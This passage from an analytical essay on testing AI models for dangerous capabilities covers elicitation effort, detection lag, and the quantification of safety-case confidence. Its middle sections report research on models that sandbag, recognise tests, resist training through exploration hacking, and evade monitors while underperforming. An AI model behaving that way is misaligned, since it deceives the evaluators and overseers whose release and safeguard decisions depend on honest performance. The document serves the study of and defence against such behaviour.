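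Small weaknesses in a test also add up. Gringras and Salahshoor consider nine aspects of a test, such as its tools, scaffold and reasoning settings. If each one preserves 95% of a model's performance and the losses multiply, the test captures 63% of it. At 90% each, it captures 39%. With rough values from public comparisons, they get about 12%. That figure shows how losses could compound but shouldn't be read as a measurement, because four of the comparisons also changed the model and a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another.

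### Training a model to do its worst

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, so OpenAI tried this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing. They rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused. They then trained it to do biology tasks using a web browser and, separately, to solve hacking challenges.

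On one set of long-form biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it beat the human experts, so the zero did not show a lack of knowledge. But the model still fell short of the experts at debugging laboratory protocols, even after training on data made for that task. Less intensive methods added little. Having many copies of the model vote on an answer didn't help in biology, and brief trials of scaffolding and training on examples helped very little in cybersecurity.

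OpenAI judged the results partly by comparison with o3, an earlier model it had placed below its High threshold. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's elicitation was some of the most thorough that any developer has published. But if its tests had missed a dangerous ability in o3, the same ability in gpt-oss would have looked acceptable too.

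Training a model to test it may create an ability that the model didn't have. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the common training methods can either make behaviour already within the model's reach more likely or extend that reach. For open-weight models the distinction hardly matters, since attackers can do the same training. For a model that people can use only through a website, a success after months of specialist training could be a false alarm unless someone steals the weights.

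### Detection that lags behind ability

Developers test a series of improving models, so an ability that testing misses in one model may be detected in a later one. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how long that delay might be.

One mathematical model of testing places all dangers on a single scale of severity, with tests for every level. In this model, a test for a level above the AI system's true level never detects an ability, so there are no false alarms. Testers estimate the system's level as the highest level that any test detects. The test sensitivity, r(y), describes how readily tests around level y detect an ability that is there.

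Only tests between the danger threshold and the system's true level can reveal that it has crossed the threshold. There are almost no such tests when the system has just crossed, so testers tend to notice late. If the sensitivity r is constant, the probability that they haven't noticed the crossing is e^(−rd), where d is how far the system is past the threshold. If r is 0.5 and the system is five levels past the threshold, that probability is e^(−2.5), or about 8%. The testers' estimate also trails the true level by about 1/r, which is two levels here.

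Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and a system that gains one level per time step. The high sensitivity is four times the low one.

| Test sensitivity | Chance of missing the crossing altogether | Average delay if detected |
|---|---|---|
| High throughout | Almost 0 | 0.5 steps |
| Low throughout | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| High up to level 6, very low above | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
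| Low up to level 6, very low above | 40% | 1.27 steps |

The delay in the last row is shorter than in the second only because it leaves out the 40% of cases in which testers never notice the crossing. If the threshold lies in the region with very low sensitivity, testers miss the crossing more than 80% of the time, however good their tests for lesser dangers are. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a testing budget between the level that models have reached and the levels above it. They expect competition to discourage this, since developers in a hurry have little time to build tests for dangers that no model yet poses.

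The percentages are illustrative. Bova and colleagues looked at real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, and found it hard to infer a sensitivity from either. They also accept that real tests can give false alarms and that miss rates may change as models improve. Another weakness is the assumption that every new level brings new tests with a fresh chance of detection, so that steady testing eventually catches up. Testing may not catch up if all the hard tests share one inadequate scaffold.

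Tests may also become less sensitive as ability rises. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities involved in AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. In the theoretical model, delays are longest when sensitivity falls as ability rises.

### How much effort is enough?

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the goal of matching the effort of a motivated attacker. It acknowledges that testers have no clear place to stop, because there will always be some way to improve a model's score. Testers could put in more effort than any likely attacker, but the paper describes this as probably too conservative and a poor use of resources. According to the paper, how much elicitation is appropriate "remains an open question".

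Company policies don't answer the question either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that ties elicitation to the resources of the relevant attackers, and scores that framework 75% on this criterion. The reviewers wanted the company to state what resources it assumed those attackers had and how much computing power it used for fine-tuning.

Repeated attempts are cheap enough that testers have little excuse for running only a few. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt at a hacking task cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so 100 attempts would cost around $1,000. An attacker with $1 million could buy 100,000. Testers have a harder time matching the work of an attacker's skilled people, because building a good scaffold or a specialist training set can take weeks and developers often give outside testers little time. According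 to Bova and colleagues, METR had far fewer resources than its own example protocol called for when it tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, and it expected its results to underestimate the model's abilities.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. Testers can aim for the budget where it is lowest. But a developer with 100 failures and no successes can't calculate cost per success, and would have to find that budget with a positive control or an easier network. An attacker with a valuable target may also be willing to spend much more.

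AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether extra computing power still lets a model solve new tasks. It has found that, at least in cybersecurity and software, the number of tokens a task requires rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would need. If the network in our example would take an expert 20 hours, as The Last Ones would, then 30 million tokens per attempt looks like a bare minimum.

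METR (2026) treats a model's score as a function of the money, time or tokens spent. If the measure is money, testers can mark a particular attacker's budget on the curve and see whether the score is still rising at that point. The price of a token keeps falling, so the same budget buys more tokens over time. A developer that matches an attacker's budget on the day of release will have to test again with more tokens if it wants to keep claiming that the model lacks the ability.

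## What if the model hides its ability?

When a developer measures its miss rate on positive controls (models it already knows to be capable), it assumes that the model under test will try as hard as the controls did. A sandbagging model holds back, perhaps to avoid extra safeguards, retraining or a decision not to release it. A developer could also train a model to sandbag so that it fools outside testers, or cause sandbagging by accident, for example in a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge.

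Suppose our developer's procedure misses 10% of the capable models that cooperate, and one capable model in five hides its ability well enough to escape detection entirely. The true miss rate is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100%, or 28%. If the developer began with a 20% probability that its model was capable, a null result should lower that to 6.5%, not the 2.4% it would calculate from the controls. Running more controls wouldn't correct the mistake, because they all cooperate. However good the scaffold, the miss rate can't fall below the proportion of capable models that hide successfully, which nobody knows. If even one in 50 does, the miss rate is at least 2%.

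### Can models tell when they are being tested?

A model that hides its ability is dangerous mainly if it does badly in tests but well in real use, which requires it to tell the two apart. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Given a random transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. In each family of closed models, the newest did best. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, is no longer among the strongest models, so today's figures are probably higher.

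These models answered a direct question about whether they were being tested, so the scores don't show how often models consider that possibility unprompted. Testers can count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, but this count is only a lower bound, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

The evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert behaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other work that found at most small effects in open-weight reasoning models. Much of this research concerns whether models behave well, not how capable they are. To sandbag, a model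 would need a reason to look weak as well as awareness of the test.

### Planting a hidden ability

Nobody has a collection of models known to hide abilities without being deliberately trained to, so researchers train some to do it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters to do a task well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The password let them confirm that the ability was still there. They then tried to recover the ability without using the password, on tasks that covered programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and finding faults in code.

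Training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training strengthens the successful ones, was less reliable. It recovered most of the programming ability but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model got so few answers right that training had few successes to strengthen.

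*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering as ways to recover hidden abilities. Activation steering pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction as it runs. The tests used password-locked models and a harder, "circuit-broken" kind, whose extra training disrupts their internal activity when the password is missing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities in these tests but steering could not, and that only fine-tuning worked for writing code.

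Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, later tried several methods on four of the benchmark's own models. These are the accuracies they reached:

| Method | Password-locked, base model | Password-locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
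| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a few selected components | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

Full fine-tuning is supposed to be the dependable method, but it scored about 30 points lower than prompting with five worked examples on the password-locked models, and 30 points higher on one of the circuit-broken models. The demonstrations came from general-knowledge questions, which may have made fine-tuning less effective. No method was best on all four models, so a developer that relied on a single method could badly underestimate some models' abilities.

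### Looking for hiders without knowing which they are

The researchers in those experiments knew which models were hiding something. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest for testers who did not have that information. A red team prepared five models for a practice game and five for the final, with two in each game hiding an ability. A blue team of three or four people had to find them. In the final, a model named Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and one named Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. Some models also had harmless quirks that looked suspicious.

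The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It accused all three innocent models of sandbagging and wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was sandbagging. The team was 95% sure that Yew, one of the innocent models, was sandbagging, though Yew was only a padded copy of the small model the team was using as its honest reference. The rules rewarded high stated probabilities, so the 95% was probably exaggerated.

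The team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and its score rose to two in five. The training worked better than that score suggests. A single demonstration of a task brought out Cedar's full ability on it. A later check showed that one demonstration would also have raised Oak's hacking score by 35 points, but the team had run out of time to try it. Training also improved models with nothing to hide, by 10 points in one case, which confused the team. This is a serious problem for someone trying to catch sandbagging, but a smaller one for a developer trying to rule out a capability, who mainly needs to know how well the model can do after training.

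Taylor and colleagues warn that with ten models and one blue team, they can't estimate detection rates or offer statistical guarantees. Training exposed both of the models that were hiding their ability in the final, but two successes out of two are compatible with a miss rate as high as 78% at a 95% confidence level. Both were versions of the same Llama model, so they hardly count as two independent cases.

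### Editing the model's internal activity

Le and colleagues used steering to recover hidden ability in 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They recorded a model's internal activity when it was answering honestly and when it was holding back, and took the difference as a direction. They then set the model's activity along that direction to the honest value in five layers. This recovered 94–101% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores, compared with 90–103% for fine-tuning and at most 3% for random noise. (Above 100%, a model did better than it had with the password.) The researchers think earlier steering often failed because the lock has a threshold, so changes below it have no effect.

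Their method failed on circuit-broken models they built themselves, where scores fell slightly. Fine-tuning those models recovered no more than 19% of the gap.

Niyigaba and colleagues prompted four larger models, of 20 to 70 billion parameters, to underperform. They then looked for attention heads, the components that pass information between words, whose activity had become less coordinated with that of related heads. Training small corrections to only those heads raised accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 17–47% to 64–77%. The results were slightly better than with ordinary fine-tuning and varied less from run to run.

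### Do planted cases resemble real ones?

A developer could find every planted ability and still miss most natural ones, because a planted control measures the miss rate for only one way of hiding, and the rate for another may be very different. Le and colleagues found one direction in models instructed to underperform and another in models trained to hide an ability behind a password. Each direction worked almost perfectly on its own kind of hiding, but the first recovered almost none of the ability hidden behind the password. Their method also needs examples of the model answering honestly, which they got by using the password. Without it, recovery fell to about 28%.

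A model that deliberately hides an ability might be harder to unlock than a password-locked one, which follows a simple rule. It could respond to context in more complicated ways, or adapt as testers try new methods. Greenblatt and colleagues note that the training they used to create the lock may also have left the hidden ability unusually easy to recover.

On the other hand, real hiding might be easier to notice. Cedar was trained to underperform, so it didn't have to reason about how to do it. A model that hid its ability without such training would probably have to work out when and how to fail, perhaps in written reasoning that a monitor could read. In the practice game, one model that learned to underperform from explicit instructions sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes.

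We can't tell which of these effects is larger, so results on planted cases don't give even an upper or lower bound on how often a procedure misses natural sandbagging. They are more useful for rejecting procedures, because any procedure that can't find a password-locked ability is inadequate. Finding one is only a minimum requirement.

### Would further training expose the ability?

One reply is that a model can't keep hiding an ability while its developer trains it to succeed at the task. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to copy correct answers. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so even occasional successes should become more common until the ability shows.

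But reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model tries. In what researchers call exploration hacking, a model hiding its ability never makes a good attempt, so its scores stay flat, as they would if it lacked the ability. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can work. The team trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to underperform when it saw signs of a safety test. On programming tasks, the model normally passed about 65% of the checks, but only about 20% when it saw those signs. Reinforcement learning barely improved the version most strongly trained to underperform. On biology questions, accuracy fell even though training rewarded it.

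Supervised training on correct examples quickly undid the hiding, taking about 100 steps on the programming tasks even though the examples came from a smaller model. Other models used as monitors could also identify the models that were hiding their ability. Jang and colleagues consider this encouraging but unsurprising, because their models reasoned openly about underperforming.

Jang and colleagues also tested whether leading models would resist training without having been trained to resist. Models rarely did when the prompt contained little more than the fact that they were in training. With fuller information and a suggested strategy, accuracy fell by as much as 58 points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though some of that drop was ordinary sandbagging or refusal. In another experiment, 12 models could find facts about their training in files. Even in the version with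 the least information, an AI judge classified 18% of responses as exploration hacking. Jang and colleagues conclude that today's models can reason about resisting training but seldom do it. That reassurance depends on the models' current tendencies, which further training can change.

Our developer is in a fairly good position to use supervised training, because human experts can carry out the attack and record how they did it. But it shouldn't use recordings from its own test range, because a model that can't hack could simply replay them. In the auditing games, one demonstration of noughts and crosses brought most models close to a perfect score, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves. The demonstrations can't be too different from the test either, since training Oak on other kinds of task didn't improve its hacking. The developer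 should train the model on attacks against other networks and then repeat the 100 attempts. If the model still fails every time, it is less likely to be hiding its ability.

Taylor and colleagues point out that this could still fail if a model performs well whenever it suspects it is being trained but continues to hide its ability at other times. For abilities beyond those of any human expert, there may also be no good demonstrations to copy. Developers would then have to rely more on reinforcement learning, the kind of training a model could most plausibly resist.

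### How developers and outside testers adjust their conclusions

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model's spoken awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training, according to Li and colleagues. Apollo Research couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Anthropic stood by its judgement that the model was safe, but said it urgently needed more realistic tests. It also tried suppressing the awareness directly. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this made the model more likely to misbehave in some tests, so the awareness had probably made some of the original results look better than they should have.

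A year later, the cautions were stronger. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. OpenAI also found that when it pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in tests without being detected. This shows that Astra can hide its ability, but not that it does so unprompted.

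The possibility that a model is hiding its ability affects how reassuring a clean record is. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. This is another null result, and the monitoring could have missed something. Readers can't interpret the result without knowing how often the monitoring catches models that are sandbagging.

Models may also be bad at gaming tests. Forkast describes an Apollo sandbagging test in which the model was completely wrong about what the testers wanted in about 70% of the samples where it tried to work this out. Such mistakes limit the damage from sandbagging for now, but they are a poor basis for a claim about later models.

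The most cautious response has been to withhold a conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. If an evaluator did the same for a dangerous capability, the missing assessment would count against release only if the developer's policy required it to show that the ability is absent, as Anthropic's old policy did.

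## How sure can a whole argument make us?

A developer that has dealt with sandbagging can still be wrong in other ways. To conclude from 100 failed cyberattacks that its model can't carry one out, it has to be right about the threat, the test, the elicitation, the scoring and the near future. Suppose it gives each of these a probability, assuming that everything above it in the list holds:

| Link in the argument | What would break it | Probability that it holds |
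|---|---|---|
| The threat model is right | The real danger is a kind of attack nobody tested | 90% |
| The test represents the threat | Real networks are easier to break into than the practice one | 80% |
| Elicitation was adequate | The model would succeed with a better scaffold | 70% |
| Scoring was correct | The testers recorded a success as a failure | 98% |
| Later improvements won't matter | Someone releases a better scaffold while the claim still applies | 85% |

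Multiplying the five figures gives about a 42% chance that the developer has shown what it claims. Although the developer is fairly confident of every link, it should think the whole argument more likely to fail than to hold. That doesn't mean the model probably has the ability, since a model can be harmless even if its testers used a poor scaffold. Similarly, METR agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it.

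### Seven parts at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues did this kind of calculation on part of a published template for a cyber inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it can't cause the harm. Developers can't test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring after release to deal with them. Barrett and colleagues filled in this part with invented details, including the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days.

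The fragment rests on three smaller claims. Monitoring would detect any novel attack within a day, staff would revise the safety case within another five days, and the company would switch the system off within a day of learning that its safety claim was false. Each claim has a piece of evidence and a side-claim that the evidence is relevant, for example, that a shutdown drill resembled a real emergency. The seventh part is a claim that the three steps would follow each other without delay.

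If the parts of an argument are independent and all necessary, the probability that the argument holds is the product of their probabilities. For an argument with seven equally probable parts to hold with 95% probability, each part must have a probability of 0.95^(1/7), or about 99.3%. The developer could therefore have only about 0.7% doubt about each part, including whether its executives would switch off a profitable product within a day.

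Another method is to add up the doubts about each part and subtract the total from 1. Seven doubts of 0.714% add up to 5%, so this method also requires about 99.3% confidence in each part for 95% overall. The two methods differ more when confidence is lower. With illustrative probabilities between 60% and 90%, multiplying them gave 17%. The doubts added up to 150%, so adding them showed only that the probability was at least zero.

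Barrett and colleagues warn that the parts may not be independent. The same team and budget might support both monitoring and shutdown, and if staff revise the safety case quickly, the company has more time to act. They list independence as an assumption of both methods, but only multiplying the parts' probabilities requires it. Adding the parts' chances of failure gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one fails, however the parts are related. If each of seven parts is 90% likely to hold, the whole argument is therefore at least 30% likely to hold. The figure is 48% if the parts are independent and 90% if they always fail together.

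(The developer's own table avoids this problem because each figure assumes that the earlier links hold. That condition is easy to forget when filling in the numbers.)

A complete safety case is much larger than this fragment. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, counted the parts of six published cases, including ones for a medical ventilator and for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from damage. The cases averaged about 370 parts, of which 110 were pieces of evidence. If a case needed all 110 pieces and they were independent, 99.3% confidence in each would give only about 45% confidence in the whole case. Reaching 95% overall would require about 99.95% confidence in each piece.

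A developer that spells out its assumptions also gets a lower total than one that leaves them out, because every added claim brings some doubt. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the method as part of a framework called Assurance 2.0, suggest raising the figures by hand to reward careful arguments. That is reasonable, but the total then depends partly on how generous the assessor is.

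### The chance that the argument is wrong

Doubt about an argument also limits how small a risk estimate can credibly be. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula in which X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument about it is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is only P(X | A), the risk if the report's argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about a thousand times the report's figure. If a more refined calculation lowered that figure to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

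Our developer can use the same formula. Suppose it thought before testing that there was a 20% chance its model had the ability, and would return to that figure if its argument were unsound. Even if a sound argument would rule out the ability completely, the 58% chance that the argument is unsound leaves a 58% × 20%, or about 12%, chance that the model has the ability. To reduce this to 1%, the developer would need to be 95% sure of the whole argument, or about 99% sure of each of its five links. More failed attempts wouldn't help much, since none of the weakest links concerns the number of attempts.

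Flawed arguments are common even in careful work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying. A safety case written shortly before a product launch is unlikely to be more reliable.

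Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into flaws of theory, model and calculation. In a rule-out claim, a wrong account of what makes AI dangerous would be a flaw in the theory, an unrealistic practice network a flaw in the model, and a scoring mistake a flaw in the calculation. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, and repeating the calculation would not have corrected the error.

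The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider is a particle accelerator in New York. One analysis put the risk that it would destroy the Earth by creating a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument after the collider had been running for five years. The argument relied on the Earth's survival of natural particle collisions as evidence that such collisions were harmless. But people can only find themselves on planets that have survived, so they would see the same thing even if such collisions often destroyed planets.

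Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original limit. The original argument was flawed but its reassuring conclusion still held, so the formula has to include P(X | not A) as well as the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues admit that P(X | not A) is usually the hardest term to estimate.

When an argument gives a moderate estimate of risk, a flaw in it might just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example from a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 1 in 10^40. The physics may well imply that figure, but nobody's arguments are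 reliable enough to justify using it as the overall risk.

Ord and colleagues assume that flawed arguments are rare, so they say their correction makes little difference to moderately large risks. If 1 in 1,000 arguments is flawed, a 10% risk hardly changes. Our developer put the chance of a flaw at 58%, so the correction can matter for rule-out claims even when the stated risk is several per cent.

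### Several arguments and their common flaws

A developer can rely less on one argument by adding another that doesn't share its weaknesses and so covers some of the cases in which the first fails. Physicists did this when they assessed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it created would evaporate. If that was wrong, the black holes would probably keep an electric charge, and charged black holes from natural collisions would already have caused visible damage. If that was wrong too, the black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

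The gain can be large if the arguments are independent, but a common flaw quickly removes it. Suppose each argument has a 5% chance of being wrong. In the last column below, 2 points of that 5% come from a threat model that all the arguments share:

| Number of arguments | Chance that all are wrong, if independent | Chance that all are wrong, with the shared threat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
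| 2 | 0.25% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.0% |

However many arguments the developer adds, the last column never falls below 2%.

The same applies to evidence within an argument. Barrett and colleagues explain that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone, but expected if the claim is true. If an independent test with a 20% miss rate and no false alarms found nothing, our developer's confidence that the model lacks the ability would rise from 80% to about 95%. A second team that borrows the first team's scaffold might miss 95% of the capable models that the first team missed, in which case its null result would raise confidence from 80% to only about 81%.

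In its 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm while in use inside the company. It would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances. Tests suggested that the model had neither ability. Because the model would need both, the argument would still hold if only one of these findings were wrong.

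Barrett later led an outside review of this case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The reviewers found that the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested and that the company hadn't ruled out sandbagging, which could undermine both halves of the case at once. They also challenged the threat model that both halves shared. In July 2024, without anyone hiding anything, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. A model with permission to make such changes might not need much stealth to do similar damage.

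This is a strong counter-example to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, though we can't tell from an accident how often deliberate sabotage would get past the same checks. The reviewers' other main example is weaker. A software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, which is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

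### Where the probabilities come from

Developers can measure some figures in these calculations, such as a miss rate estimated with positive controls. Others are predictions about people or technology, which developers usually have to get from experts. In the Delphi method, for example, experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds.

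Barrett and colleagues tried this with a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, assigning them roles such as economist or policy analyst. They first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel gave less extreme forecasts than the site's human forecasters and was better calibrated, meaning that events it called 70% likely, for example, came closer to happening 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster informative, since someone who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated if half the events happen.

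The panel then judged eight doubts about the cyber template. It rated seven of them 62% to 73% likely to be justified, including that serious attacks might stay secret and that commercial pressure might discourage a shutdown. It gave only 19% to the possibility that models would scheme to resist fine-tuning. If the eight doubts were independent, these figures would leave about a 1 in 3,700 chance that none was justified. (The template was unfinished, and Barrett and colleagues expected developers to resolve most of the doubts.)

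The answers varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points when Barrett and colleagues repeated the exercise ten times. They consider this reproducibility an advantage over human panels, and it makes the figures easier to check. But 50 copies of one model share its training and probably its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The method also gives more weight to panellists whose answers change least between rounds, whether or not those answers are well informed. A newer model would probably forecast better, but its copies would still be likely to share mistakes.

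Human experts can be badly calibrated too. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, not knowing that radioactivity heated it. It is about 4.5 billion years old. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The engineers' estimate was close to that rate, so expert judgement was useful, but NASA had to know which experts to believe.

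Few experts in any field could show that they are reliable enough for the seven-part argument. To show with 95% confidence that someone's judgements are right at least 99.3% of the time, a developer would need to see more than 400 correct judgements in a row. People who judge whether AI companies would follow their shutdown procedures have no such record.

Incentives also distort these estimates, because developers who write their own safety cases usually want to release the product. Ord et al. and Barrett et al. both recommend having a second team argue the opposite side. Barrett et al. mention an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

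### Should developers calculate a total?

Many safety engineers think developers shouldn't put a number on their confidence in a whole argument. In a NASA report titled *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) knew of little evidence that any proposed method would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters of a method usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of testing the method against experience. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

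A calculation can also include only the doubts somebody has written down. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that the original cyber template gave evidence for its claim about novel attacks but no argument connecting the two. A missing step like that doesn't lower the product of the probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore apply probabilities only after checking that the logic is complete, and recommend using them mainly for less critical systems.

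The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case chose not to publish numbers. They thought the necessary probabilities were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped too much, and their main disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right thing. Instead they judged that the stealth tests gave "moderate confirmation" that the model lacked top human-level stealth on those tasks, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked such stealth in real use. Readers can see from these ratings where the argument weakens, which they couldn't from a single percentage, but they still have to guess how strong "moderate" is.

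*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) offers a good practical reply to these objections. It argues that when doing nothing is itself a choice, people have to work with imprecise and disputed expert probabilities. An executive who refuses to estimate a probability still has to decide whether to release the model. Writing the estimate down at least lets others ask where it came from.

The estimates can also help developers decide which doubt to resolve first, even if nobody should trust the total. In Barrett and colleagues' example, one doubt was that past attacks had gone undetected for weeks. Resolving it would raise the probability of one part of the argument from 60% to 85%, and the total from 17% to 25%. Another doubt was that executives might ignore the shutdown procedure. Resolving that would raise a different part from 80% to 90%, but the total only to 20%. Resolving the first doubt would help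 more whatever the other five figures were, because each improvement multiplies the total by a fixed amount. Barrett and colleagues recommend the method for such comparisons, not for setting an absolute level of confidence. NCC Group (2024), a security company, similarly says the method's purpose is to explore trade-offs, "not deliver verdict".

Diemert and Weber estimate that the calculation takes 13 to 26 hours for a case with about 350 parts, assuming an average of five minutes to judge each piece of evidence. Examining the evidence properly takes much longer, and the review of Google DeepMind's case took about four person-months.

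Developers may be tempted to give that work to AI systems. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that AI-generated safety cases can look coherent without anyone understanding them. They propose testing whether the decision-maker can explain the case, predict what would change it and challenge its assumptions. They haven't yet tried those tests on real decision-makers. If one AI system writes the argument and another supplies the probabilities, the developer may get an overall probability without learning which parts of the argument are weak.

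## How should the required confidence rise with the severity of harm?

After checking its whole argument, the developer in our example estimated about a 12% chance that its model could carry out the attack. Whether that is low enough depends on what would happen if the developer were wrong, which no test can determine.

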